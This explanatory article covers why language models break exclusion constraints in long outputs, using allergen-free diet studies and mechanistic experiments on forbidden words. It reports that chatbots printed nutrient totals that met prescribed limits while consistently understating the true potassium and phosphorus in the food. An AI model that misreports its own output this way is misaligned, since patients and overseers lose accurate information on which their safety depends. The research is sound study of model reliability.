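# Why language models break safety exclusions in long plans, and how well checks catch it

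## What a hard constraint is and why one failure spoils a plan

A hard constraint is a requirement that every item of an output must meet, so that one violation makes the whole output unacceptable. An exclusion constraint is a hard constraint that forbids something, such as an allergen in a diet or a particular drug in a treatment plan. People often include such exclusions in requests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model usually complies, but it sometimes returns a long and otherwise competent plan that contains what the user ruled out.

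### One pesto in 35 items

A person with a tree-nut allergy asks a model for a week of food without tree nuts. The plan has three meals and two snacks a day, or 35 items. It is varied, cheap and well balanced, and 34 of the items are safe, but Thursday's dinner is pasta with jarred pesto that contains cashew.

Supermarket pesto often contains other nuts, according to the Children and Young People's Allergy Network Scotland, although the traditional recipe calls for pine nuts. *Advice on nut avoidance*, from Cambridge University Hospitals, also mentions Brazil nut and warns that pesto is used in salad dressings and sandwich fillings. A plan that lists only "pesto" doesn't show which nuts are in it. Chatbots often leave such gaps. Three reviewers checked chatbot meal plans for dialysis patients in *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*. The most common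 error was a composite food with an incomplete description, such as a flan with no ingredients. The share of outputs with this error ranged from 20% for Gemini to 70% for Claude.

Peanuts and tree nuts are the foods most commonly known to cause anaphylaxis, according to Anaphylaxis UK's *Peanuts and tree nuts* (2026). Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that affects the airway, breathing or circulation and in rare cases kills. The 34 safe items do not offset that risk, so the whole plan counts as a failure.

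Most of what people want from a plan is a preference, or soft constraint. A plan that misses one is worse but still usable. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies planning software in which users mark their own constraints as hard or soft. It gives the example of cooking for someone with a gluten sensitivity, where avoiding gluten is a strict rule and the choice between spaghetti, linguine and penne is a matter of taste.

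Violations can be counted per item or per plan, and the difference matters because one failure is enough to spoil a plan. The item-level violation rate is the share of items that break the constraint, here 1 in 35, or 2.9%. The plan-level violation rate is the share of whole plans with at least one violation. A grader who counted items would give this plan 97%, even though the pesto would make the person who eats it ill.

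Plans with several different constraints show the same gap. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), which treats dietary restrictions in travel plans as hard constraints, reports both the share of plans that meet all of the user's hard constraints and a "micro" rate, which is the share of individual constraints met across all plans. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, similarly distinguishes strict satisfaction (every constraint holds at once) from average satisfaction (constraints are counted individually). On the travel tasks of *DeepPlanning* (2026), models met most individual requirements, but the best model produced a fully correct plan in only 35.0% of cases, because one overspent budget or schedule clash made the whole plan incorrect.

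### Why a prohibition is not a lock

A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token and adds it to the context, and the model computes again, until the plan is complete. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, describe this as sampling from a distribution of plausible continuations.

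The words "no tree nuts" are part of the context, so they change the probabilities of the words the model might write next. After "a handful of", "cashews" becomes much less likely and "grapes" more likely, but the instruction does not set any probability to zero. In conventional planning software, by contrast, a schedule that breaks a hard constraint does not count as a solution. Lee and colleagues point out that constraints in a prompt are "neither guaranteed nor enforced" and therefore behave more like soft constraints.

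Pesto is harder still to exclude, because a plan can include it without using the word "cashew". The instruction has to make both words less likely, and it can do that for "pesto" only if the model connects pesto with cashews.

### The chance of at least one violation

Suppose that every item in a plan has the same chance *p* of breaking the exclusion, and that what happens at one item has no bearing on any other. An item is then clean with probability 1 − *p*. Independent probabilities multiply, so all *n* items are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one violation is

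1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For small rates this is close to *n* times *p*. With 35 items it gives:

| Item-level violation rate | Chance of at least one violation in 35 items |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 7% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.35% |
| 0.0029% (1 in 35,000) | 0.1% |

If a model gets 499 items in 500 right, about one in fifteen of its weekly plans would still contain a tree nut. Someone who asked for a new plan every week for a year would have a 97% chance of receiving at least one plan with a tree nut. To keep plan failures below 1 in 1,000, the model must make no more than roughly one error in 35,000 items.

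Rates that low are also hard to demonstrate. A tester would need about 3,000 plans in a row without a violation to be 95% confident that the plan-level rate is below 1 in 1,000. *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT* (2023) examined 56 diets. Even if a test of that size found no violations, the plan-level rate could still be about 5%.

People have used the formula to argue about whether language models can write anything long. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the pessimistic argument, in which an error rate of 1% per token means a 100-token text is entirely correct only about 37% of the time, and longer texts are hopeless. The paper rejects the premise because models do write coherent pages and often correct themselves midway, which suggests that errors gather at a few key tokens while the rest are nearly free of risk.

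The risk surely varies between items in a meal plan too, since muesli can easily break a tree-nut exclusion and an apple cannot. Unequal rates make little difference here. If 30 of the 35 items carry no risk and the other five carry 7% each, the average is still 1%, and the chance of a spoiled plan is 30.4%, compared with 29.7% if every item carried 1%.

The assumption that violations are independent matters much more. If a model that loses track of the allergy loses it for the whole week, violations will cluster in fewer plans. If 1% of items break the constraint and every bad plan contains five violations, only 7% of plans would be bad. But one error can also make later errors more likely, which pushes the share of bad plans up. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them each turn to look up a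 word and add its number to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, except in models that reasoned before answering.

Hou and colleagues tested the formula's assumption of a constant, independent error rate on letter substitution, long addition and a multiplication task from quantum physics. The assumption did not fit any of their 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short outputs, then collapsed at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps. Those lengths don't carry over to diet planning, because each of the tasks has a single correct answer and diet planning has very many. Even so, an error rate measured on a one-day menu may be too low for a month of menus.

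### Four ways the pesto could get in

The same pesto containing cashew can end up in Thursday's dinner for four reasons, which need different remedies. The model may lack the information that the pesto contains cashew. It may have that information but not take the rule into account. Its tendency to follow pasta and basil with pesto may outweigh the rule. Or the rule may no longer be in its context when it writes the dinner.

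Knowledge errors are violations that come from missing knowledge, and people make them too. In an observational study from 2015, which *Evaluating Eye Tracking Technology in Nursing Education* summarises, 40% of nursing students gave a patient a contraindicated drug. The students who missed the problem had looked at much the same things as those who caught it. Their main gap was in pharmacology (some did not recognise amoxicillin as a type of penicillin), so telling them to look harder at the allergy record would not have helped.

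An oversight error is a violation that the model commits even though its input states the constraint and it has the knowledge to apply it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors of this kind from ignorance, using trivia questions and three small open models. They asked each question six times and counted the answer as known if the model was right every time, and as unknown if it was never right. They then changed the surrounding text, in some versions only by asking for factual answers, and the models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of these answers, depending on the model and the setting, but at most about 3% of the answers the model had never known. The models are old, but the method still works for the pesto example. If the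 model, asked separately, reliably answers that jars of pesto often contain tree nuts, ignorance was not the problem.

A model can also represent a requirement internally without using it in its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with an unstated requirement. One example is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where many models answer "walk" even though the car has to be there. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of two open models could tell whether the requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy in one and 88% in the other. The researchers then copied activity from a prompt that stated the requirement into one that did not. This moved the first model strongly towards the right answer but barely changed the second. These results show that a model can fail in this way, but they are little evidence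 of how often it happens in diet plans, because a tree-nut allergy that the user has typed in is a much plainer constraint than a car wash's need for a car.

Habit is easiest to see when a model breaks a rule it has just read. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), researchers asked models to suggest papers from peer-reviewed journals only. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke the rule in 74.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.0%, mostly by naming conference papers. Often these were real papers with correct details, which suggests that the models gave what they remembered best. Habit should cause fewer violations in a meal plan than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose a rule that the models could not always satisfy from memory, whereas nut-free dinners are plentiful. A violation caused by habit is still an oversight error, since the model had both the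 rule and the knowledge to apply it.

The last cause is that the model's input no longer states the rule, which makes it different from a knowledge error or an oversight. A user may mention the allergy at the start of a long session and ask for the meal plan hours later. In between, the software may have replaced the early messages with a short summary to save space, a step known as compaction. If the summary keeps the user's love of Italian food but drops the allergy, the model writes the plan without that information.

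Medicine has long classified human errors in a similar way. *Medication error in anaesthesia and critical care* distinguishes mistakes, which come from faulty knowledge or judgement, from slips, in which someone follows a routine where it doesn't belong, and from lapses of memory.

### The opposite error

A cautious model can also leave out food the person could safely eat. Coconut, nutmeg and butternut squash all have "nut" in their names, but none is related to peanuts or tree nuts, and Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust's *Peanut and Tree Nut Allergy* (2025) advises against avoiding them unless they are known to cause a problem. A filter that searched the plan for the letters "nut" would remove all three but miss the nuts in the pesto.

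The scope of the exclusion is partly a medical decision. Many people with a tree-nut allergy react to only one type of nut, and Anaphylaxis UK advises people to avoid only the foods they are allergic to (*Seeds and foods with "nuts" in the name*, 2026). But CUH often recommends that children avoid all nuts, and considers this safer for many adults too because of contamination.

Official allergen lists differ too. The US Food and Drug Administration removed coconut and several other foods from its list of tree-nut allergens in January 2025, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on food labels. Pine nuts stayed on the list, according to a bulletin from DATCP, Wisconsin's consumer protection agency. In the UK, pine nuts are not among the 14 major allergens, and a packet labelled "nut free" may still contain them. A traditional pesto, which is made with pine nuts, therefore violates a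 tree-nut exclusion under the American list but not under the British one, so anyone counting violations has to choose a list first.

Needless exclusions reduce the variety of a diet and can make it less nutritious. Even without allergy restrictions, the chatbot meal plans in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* supplied too little energy, and some of Gemini's were too low in vitamins.

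Instructions to be more careful can make this worse. Li and colleagues also tested a version of their questions in which the hidden requirement no longer applied, and 7 of 14 models still tended to answer as if it did. Four prompting strategies, including asking the model to list preconditions first, raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average when the requirement did apply. But they widened the gap between the two versions by more than 40 points, because the models now assumed requirements that didn't apply.

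Any check on a plan should be scored on both how many violations it catches and how many safe items it rejects, because a checker that rejected everything would catch every violation. The plan-level formula also applies to false alarms, so a checker that wrongly flags 1% of safe items will flag about 30% of safe 35-item plans.

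## Elimination diets written by chatbots

An elimination diet leaves out one or more foods completely, usually because they make the person ill. *Vegan diets from an allergy point of view*, a position paper by allergy specialists, describes it as the usual long-term treatment for food allergy. A request for such a diet is a simple exclusion constraint, and a dietitian can check the chatbot's menu by reading it.

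### Almond milk in nut-free diets

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Paweł Niszczota and Iga Rybicka asked it for 56 diets for imaginary people with food allergies. They published the results as *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*. The requests covered 14 allergens: cereals containing gluten, eggs, fish, crustaceans, molluscs, peanuts, soya, milk, nuts, celery, mustard, sesame, sulphites and lupin. They had four levels; the first gave no detailed instructions, and the later ones added demands such as a second allergen or a low-calorie diet. A qualified dietitian assessed the answers, chiefly on whether they left out the forbidden food.

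Niszczota told Fox News that four of the 56 diets (7.1%) contained the allergen they were meant to exclude. In each case, ChatGPT had put almond milk in a nut-free diet. Medical Xpress (2023) reported only one unsafe diet, also with almond milk, but Niszczota's own count is more authoritative.

Wrong portion sizes and calorie figures were more common than forbidden foods. Some diets cut calories severely without a warning, and the menus repeated the same foods so often that Niszczota doubted anyone would follow them for long. Otherwise the meals broadly followed dietary guidelines, with fish and poultry replacing some of the meat. Some answers also reminded users to read food labels.

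### How much 4 in 56 can tell us

The researchers counted whole diets, so 7.1% (4 of 56) is a plan-level violation rate. This estimate is very rough. Its exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0% to 17.3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one bad diet in 50 to about one in six.

The interval assumes that every diet had the same chance of failing, which is doubtful because all four failures involved nuts. Fourteen allergens at four levels make 56 combinations, so the researchers probably requested one diet for each. If so, only a few diets had to be free of nuts, unless the researchers often chose nuts as a second allergen. The failure rate among those diets could then be far above 7.1%. None of the failures involved the other 13 allergens, but with so few diets, that is weak evidence that chatbots reliably exclude them.

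Niszczota also named the small number of prompts as a limitation. OpenAI has since made it practical to send the same prompt many times, which would show whether almond milk turns up in every nut-free diet or only occasionally. The researchers also took ChatGPT's first answer without following up, whereas a real user might have spotted the almond milk and asked for a replacement. They tested only one early version of one chatbot, and OpenAI had updated ChatGPT seven times by the time of the Fox News interview.

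The study showed that this kind of failure happened in a product people were already using. Its results can't be used to estimate how often the failure happened for any particular allergen, and they provide very little evidence about today's models.

### Why almond milk gets through

Almond milk, unlike pesto made with cashews, has the nut in its name, and a model that can write a balanced diet has almost certainly learned that almonds are nuts. Including almond milk in a nut-free diet therefore looks like an oversight error. Asking the same version of ChatGPT separately whether almond milk is safe for someone with a nut allergy would help confirm this.

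Almond milk may have appeared because it replaced another food. It is a familiar alternative to cow's milk, and *Cow's Milk Substitutes for Children* names nut allergy as one of its drawbacks. The position paper on vegan diets adds that legumes, nuts and seeds, which often replace animal foods, can trigger severe allergic reactions. Excluding milk therefore makes a nut product more likely to appear on the menu of someone who must avoid both. Soya and oat milk, the other common plant milks, pose a similar problem, since Niszczota and Rybicka's study includes soya among its 14 allergens and counts oats as a cereal containing gluten.

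This is an interpretation, and none of the diet studies described here tests it. There is some evidence for a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT routinely included almond milk in healthy breakfasts. About two weeks after the allergy test, ChatGPT wrote a one-day menu for a person with type 2 diabetes, which Chatelan, Clerc and Fonta (2023) printed in *ChatGPT and Future Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*. Breakfast included a cup of unsweetened almond milk, although nobody had asked for a dairy-free menu and the same day's food included string cheese and Greek yogurt. In *Benchmarking ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models for Personalized Stage-Specific Dietary Recommendations*, two later models, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini, also suggested almond milk to people with chronic kidney disease, and the researchers objected only that it was expensive and hard to find.

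A tester could separate the two explanations by requesting many nut-free diets, half of them also free of milk. If almond milk appeared mostly in the milk-free half, the model would more likely be using it as a substitute for milk. If it appeared equally often in both halves, the model would more likely be repeating common wording from its training text. Both explanations could be true, since a food that often replaces milk will also appear often in the recipes and menus the model trained on.

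### Spinach and avocado on a dialysis menu

Chatelan and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to define the ideal diet for a stricter medical case, a person on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood because the kidneys no longer can. These patients often have to limit potassium because too much can disturb the heart's rhythm. ChatGPT's answer was fairly detailed and accurate, and included lowering potassium and phosphorus, limiting fluids and consulting a renal dietitian. When the researchers then asked for a week of menus, ChatGPT included spinach and avocado, both rich in potassium, without any warning.

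A lost instruction probably didn't cause this. In the diabetes test, the researchers asked for the menu as a follow-up in the same conversation, without naming the disease again, and they describe the dialysis test as a repeat of that test. At the time, ChatGPT could handle a conversation of about 3,000 words, so its own advice about potassium should still have been in its context when it wrote the menus.

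The remaining explanations are missing knowledge and habit. The researchers did not report asking ChatGPT whether spinach is high in potassium, so missing knowledge remains possible, although the fact is common in patient leaflets. The menus suggest habit, because they closely resembled the ones for type 2 diabetes, with the same grilled chicken and salmon. The diabetes breakfast had also included avocado. ChatGPT seems to have written a generic healthy menu for the week and adjusted it too little for patients who have to limit many otherwise healthy foods.

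The case is an anecdote, with no count of menus or unsuitable foods. It is also a less clear violation than almond milk in a nut-free diet. Potassium has a daily limit, so a small portion of spinach may fit if the rest of the day is low in potassium, and Chatelan and colleagues called these foods "not optimal" rather than forbidden. But the case does show that a chatbot stating a rule correctly is poor evidence that its plan will comply.

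For that reason, a chatbot can look safer in a test of its advice than in a test of its menus. *Evaluating the appropriateness of ChatGPT in providing dietary advice* rates the chatbot's advice as largely appropriate and safe, with more caution needed for chronic kidney disease. ChatGPT's first answer to Chatelan and colleagues would have received a similar rating.

Language models have made similar mistakes with other diseases. *Med-Diet* compared its own diet-planning system with several general-purpose models. GPT-4o suggested kelp soup, which is high in iodine, to patients with an overactive thyroid. Llama-3.3-70B suggested seafood high in purines to patients with gout, a disease in which a breakdown product of purines forms painful crystals in the body. The paper describes such suggestions as occasional and gives no rate. Because kelp soup and seafood are healthy for most people, a reader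 who doesn't know the rule can easily miss the mistake.

### Limits met only on paper

In 2025 Shi, Hamdan and colleagues published a larger test on dialysis diets, *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*. They wrote profiles of 50 imaginary patients based on US national statistics and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama for a one-day meal plan for each. The prompts gave exact targets, such as no more than 2,900 mg of potassium and 850 mg of phosphorus a day for one patient. They also asked the chatbots to look the information up and list the nutrient content of every meal. The researchers switched on search and reasoning features where available.

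The researchers then made two comparisons. They first checked the totals that each chatbot printed against the limits in the prompt, with a tolerance of 10%. Then they looked up the same foods in government nutrient databases and checked whether the printed totals were right. For potassium the two comparisons gave very different results:

| Chatbot | Printed potassium total within the patient's limit | Printed potassium total within 10% of the database figure |
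|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (o3-mini) | 96% of plans | 40% of plans |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 76% | 20% |

All four chatbots tended to understate potassium and phosphorus, which is more dangerous for these patients than overstating them. A patient who relied on a plan's stated totals would usually conclude that it met the limit, but those totals would usually be wrong. The table doesn't show how many plans exceeded the limit, because a plan can understate its potassium even when the true amount is below 2,900 mg.

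This failure is different from the spinach on the 2023 menu. The chatbots responded to the limit, since they nearly always printed a number below it, but the numbers did not match the food. Missing knowledge is probably part of the cause, because the models had to supply mineral contents for dozens of foods and portion sizes. But random errors would be too high about as often as too low. The models consistently understated the two minerals, which suggests that the limit in the prompt may also have led them to print lower numbers. The study had no comparison prompts without limits, so it can't confirm this.

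The study has almost no data on allergies. Only one of the 50 patients had a fish allergy and one a peanut allergy, so the four chatbots wrote just eight plans for patients with allergies.

### The audit of 2,464 plans from GPT-5

Liu, Tao and Tu (2026) ran the largest recent test of chatbot diets, reported in *Auditing Nutritional and Behavioral Risk in Large Language Model–Generated Dietary Recommendations*. They combined 11 kinds of user, 7 dietary goals and 4 tones of response into 308 scenarios. They sent each scenario to OpenAI's GPT-5 eight times, producing 2,464 three-day plans, and sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and three Qwen3 models. *JMIR AI* accepted the paper in November 2026.

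A program extracted the daily energy and the balance of protein, fat and carbohydrate stated in each plan, and compared them with guideline thresholds for that kind of user. It also searched the text for risky wording such as "cheat day" and "detox". The researchers combined the two parts into one risk score, weighted 60% for nutrition and 40% for wording.

GPT-5's risk scores on this scale were low, with a median of zero and a mean of 0.008. A few higher scores formed a long tail, reaching 0.117, or 11.7% of the theoretical maximum. The mean was highest for users with type 2 diabetes, at 0.033, and scores were also higher when the user wanted to lose weight or control blood sugar. The tone of the response made no detectable difference to the scores.

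For the other four models, users in the second trimester of pregnancy had the highest risk of any group, mostly because the plans' stated energy was too low. Between 54.0% and 83.5% of these models' plans for pregnant users fell below the audit's floor of 2,200 kcal a day. GPT-5 did better, but 26.3% of its plans for pregnant users also fell short (59 of the 224 implied by the study design). The researchers paired every kind of user with every goal, so some of these prompts asked for weight loss during pregnancy. Those requests conflicted with the guideline, and a low-energy plan was partly what the user had asked for.

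The true shortfall may be larger for some models, because the audit relied on the plans' declared energy. Liu and colleagues recalculated a subsample of 25 plans from the listed foods, using US government food data. Of the 23 they could evaluate, 13 had declared energy within 10% of the recalculated value. GPT-4o mini overstated energy by a median of 21% and Qwen3-32B by 42%. At those rates, a plan that declared 2,200 kcal would supply only about 1,820 or 1,550 kcal, respectively. The subsample is far too small for precise corrections, but it shows that a check of a plan's own totals can pass a plan whose food does not match them. Shi and colleagues found the same weakness with potassium.

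The audit scores energy, macronutrients and risky wording but not allergens, so a plan meant to be nut-free could include cashew pesto and still get a perfect score of zero. Liu and colleagues call the score a screening signal rather than a measure of safety, partly because nobody has compared it with dietitians' judgement.

Adding an allergen term to the score would not be enough, because in a weighted average, good marks in other areas can offset a bad one. *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses* (Ruíz Núñez, 2026) proposes a veto for diet advice to cancer patients. Reviewers would raise a critical flag for any serious safety concern, and the flag would override all other marks, however clear or helpful the response was. The proposal still needs validation, but a veto is the right form for an exclusion constraint.

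### No current violation rate

Nobody appears to have published an allergen violation rate for the chatbots of 2026. The 7.1% from January 2023 is the figure writers on the subject still cite. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025), a review from August 2025, lists nine works on chatbots and dietary recommendations, and only Niszczota and Rybicka's is about food allergies.

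The tests that followed in 2026 mostly measured nutrients. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) asked five chatbots for weight-loss diets for 15-year-olds. The plans averaged 695 kcal a day less than a dietitian's reference diets, a serious shortfall for a growing teenager, but the sample prompt did not exclude any food. In *Compliance of large language model generated meal plans with polish dietary recommendations*, Dobrowolski (2026) had three chatbots each write 35 days of meals and compared the meals with general healthy-eating advice.

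*Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* comes closer to a safety test. It covers plans from Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for women with a hormonal disorder. Separately from the overall quality score, the researchers flagged specific dangers, but their flags did not cover allergens. All six of Gemini's plans provided too little energy, three had unclear portion sizes and one included a claim of treatment or cure.

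Developers of specialised systems have offered demonstrations rather than failure rates. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent System Driven by LLMs for Meal-Level Personalized Nutrition Management* (2026) prints the meal recommendation its system gave after the developers added "seafood allergy" to a user's record. One recommendation can show that the system reads the allergy field, but a system that failed one time in ten would usually pass the same demonstration.

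The old figure is a poor estimate for current models, which have improved greatly since January 2023 and may well leave almond milk out of nearly every nut-free diet. The newer nutrition studies can't confirm this, because a model can get better at balancing a diet without getting better at excluding a food, and none of these studies measured exclusion on more than a few plans.

The missing test would not be hard to run. Niszczota and Rybicka suggested in 2023 that researchers use elimination diets to compare models, and the audit of GPT-5 shows that a small team can now collect thousands of plans. If 2,464 plans failed independently at a rate of 7.1%, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, whereas the original 56 plans give a range of 2% to 17%. If none failed, the rate would be below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues' automated parser would not be enough.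 Someone would have to check the actual foods, including compound foods such as pesto, and the prompts would need to include pairs of allergens such as milk and nuts, where the usual substitute for one contains the other.

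## Telling a model not to use a word

ChatGPT seemed to include almond milk in nut-free diets because habit outweighed the rule against nuts. Such habits are hard to measure with menus, because nobody recorded how likely almond milk was before the user ruled out nuts, and someone has to check every ingredient to count the violations. Single words are easier to test. A researcher can measure the probability an open model gives to a word before forbidding it, then use a program to search the answers for it.

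### How likely the word was before the ban

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, not to use a particular word. The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is ___" or "beans" for "Spill the ___". A fifth of the prompts were idioms, a fifth were facts, and the rest covered common sense, short creative contexts and surreal sentences. To check that the intended answer was the natural one, Rana had another language model answer each prompt without seeing the target and kept only the prompts where the two matched.

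The small model received every prompt in two versions. One asked only for a one-word answer, and the other added an instruction such as 'Do not use the word "Paris" anywhere in your answer'. Rana collected 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, or 40,000 in total, and counted those containing the forbidden word as violations.

Rana's central measure is semantic pressure, written P0. It is the probability that the model answers with the word when nobody has forbidden it. A model can spell the same word in several ways ("Paris", "paris" or "PARIS", with or without a space in front), so Rana adds up the variants:

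P0 = sum over all spellings *v* of P(*v*) × P(the word ends there, given *v*)

The second factor keeps "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". A P0 of 0.9 means the model would answer "Paris" nine times out of ten without a ban.

Rana then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of a violation from the pressure:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At P0 = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67, which gives a violation rate of 6.5%. At P0 = 0.9 it is −0.47, which gives 38.6%. The observed rates follow the same trend:

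| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Observed violation rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 38.6% |

The top and bottom rows differ from the curve partly because most prompts lie near the ends of the scale. At pressures of exactly 0 and 1, the curve gives 5.0% and 45.3%, which is closer to what Rana observed. Pressure predicts these group averages well, but individual prompts scatter widely around the curve, so a high P0 is a much more reliable warning about a class of prompts than about any single one.

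### What the ban changes inside the model

To find out why some bans fail, Rana had the model always pick the most probable next token, then sorted the prompts by whether the answer contained the forbidden word despite the ban. It did for 624 prompts (failures) and did not for 1,876 (successes). Rana then measured suppression, which is P0 minus the word's probability under the ban (P1).

Among the high-pressure prompts (P0 of 0.8 or more), the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes and by only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because a prompt can only fail if the word stays probable. In the 62 low-pressure prompts where the model broke the ban, the ban had *raised* the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In the other 942, it lowered the probability by 0.02, since there was little to lower. Weighted by the number of prompts, the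 two effects roughly cancel, so in this test forbidding a word the model was unlikely to use had almost no effect on average, although in a few cases it produced the violation.

The next step was to find where in the model the difference arises. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer adds something to a running internal state, and the model computes its word probabilities from the state after the last layer. A technique called the logit lens applies that same computation after every layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there.

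Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability in any group. It emerged in layers 22 to 27. In high-pressure prompts without a ban, its probability rose to 0.94 in the later failures and 0.93 in the later successes, so the two groups looked the same. With the ban, it peaked around layer 25 in successes and then fell to 0.22, while in failures it kept rising to 0.86. (These figures cover only the word's first token, which a permitted word may share, so they don't match the suppression figures exactly.)

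In each layer, attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text, including the ban, and the feed-forward network then transforms the state at the current position using associations from training. In layer 27, the feed-forward network added 12.4 points to the forbidden word's raw score in high-pressure failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, each part contributed nearly the same amount in both groups. A successful ban therefore seems to work mostly by reducing how much the feed-forward network adds to the word's score, and to a lesser extent through what attention subtracts.

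These measurements are correlations, so Rana also intervened with activation patching on 250 prompts. Rana ran the model on the prompt with the ban, but at one layer, at the position where the answer begins, replaced the internal state with the one from the run without the ban. The remaining layers then ran as usual. If the word's probability changed, the replaced state was carrying some of the ban's effect.

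Replacing the state in layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In successes, replacing it after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, because this removed the suppression. In failures, replacing it after layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more likely there. Rana also reports a rise of 0.38 in successes after layer 27, but that is the last layer, so replacing the state there restores the answer the model gives without a ban.

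Bans probably backfire less often than the patching result for failures suggests. Rana took 50 prompts from each pressure range, so low-pressure failures make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. In those failures, the ban typically raises the word's probability.

### How often naming the word backfires

Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. Something similar could happen in a language model, because the instruction "do not say Paris" puts "Paris" into the context, where it may cue the model to say the word. Researchers call this priming.

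Rana looked for priming in the model's attention. In 90% of failures, the model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "Do not". The same was true in 93% of successes, so the pattern does not distinguish failures from successes. A tester who flagged every prompt with this pattern would flag about 2,300 of the 2,500 prompts. Of those, 24% would be failures, compared with 25% of all prompts, so the flag would be useless. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and had several other errors. Rana has since corrected them and rerun every experiment, so figures from the first version are out of date.

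A better sign of failure is whether the ban raised the word's probability, which happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. About 41% of the prompts flagged this way would be failures. But this sign would miss most failures in this model, because they came from a ban that was too weak. In 40% of failures the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but the model still used the word, and in the remaining 33% the ban made little difference.

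Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, put more emphasis on backfiring. They told nine open models "do not mention X", added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X. Most models showed a rebound, which was strongest when the added text was about the same topic. However, their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the longest stretches of text, and a word that has just appeared may be more probable whether or not it was forbidden. Some of the models, such as GPT-2, had not been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b showed almost no rebound.

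### Bans in longer answers

A ban on a word is unusually hard to follow when the task calls for a one-word answer such as "Paris", because no other answer is as good. A longer text leaves room to write about something else. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as describing an Arctic environment, with and without an instruction not to mention a white bear. The concept appeared by name in 10% of the texts written without the instruction and in none of those written with it. The second figure may overstate how well the ban worked, because the researchers also say that they excluded outputs containing the forbidden concept from their analyses of the bans.

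The texts written under a ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without one. When the researchers forbade any mention of self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead. A classifier could also still detect the concept in the model's internal state.

The game of Taboo tests longer answers under more pressure. A player must describe a word for others to guess without using the most obvious words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) copied 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked two open models for descriptions of up to 30 words. The prompt listed the forbidden words and also banned any word with the same root.

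When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, 63% to 70% of descriptions contained one of them or a closely related word, so the ban ruled out words the models would often use. With the ban in the prompt, Google's small Gemma 3 4B complied with the rules on 91.2% of cards. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, complied on 97.4% when it reasoned step by step before answering, but on only 72.2% when the researchers switched reasoning off. A description also failed if it contained the word it was meant to describe.

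The 25-point gap suggests that many violations are oversights that a model can avoid by working through the rules first. However, only the reasoning runs used a repetition penalty, which makes words already in the text less probable. Depending on how the software applies it, the penalty may also have discouraged the forbidden words, because they appeared in the prompt, and so contributed to the gap.

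People showed a similar pattern. Human players who described cards on the spot avoided the forbidden words and words related to them on 82.1% of cards, and those who had time to think did so on 97.5%. Each figure comes from only about 40 descriptions.

### Blocking words during generation

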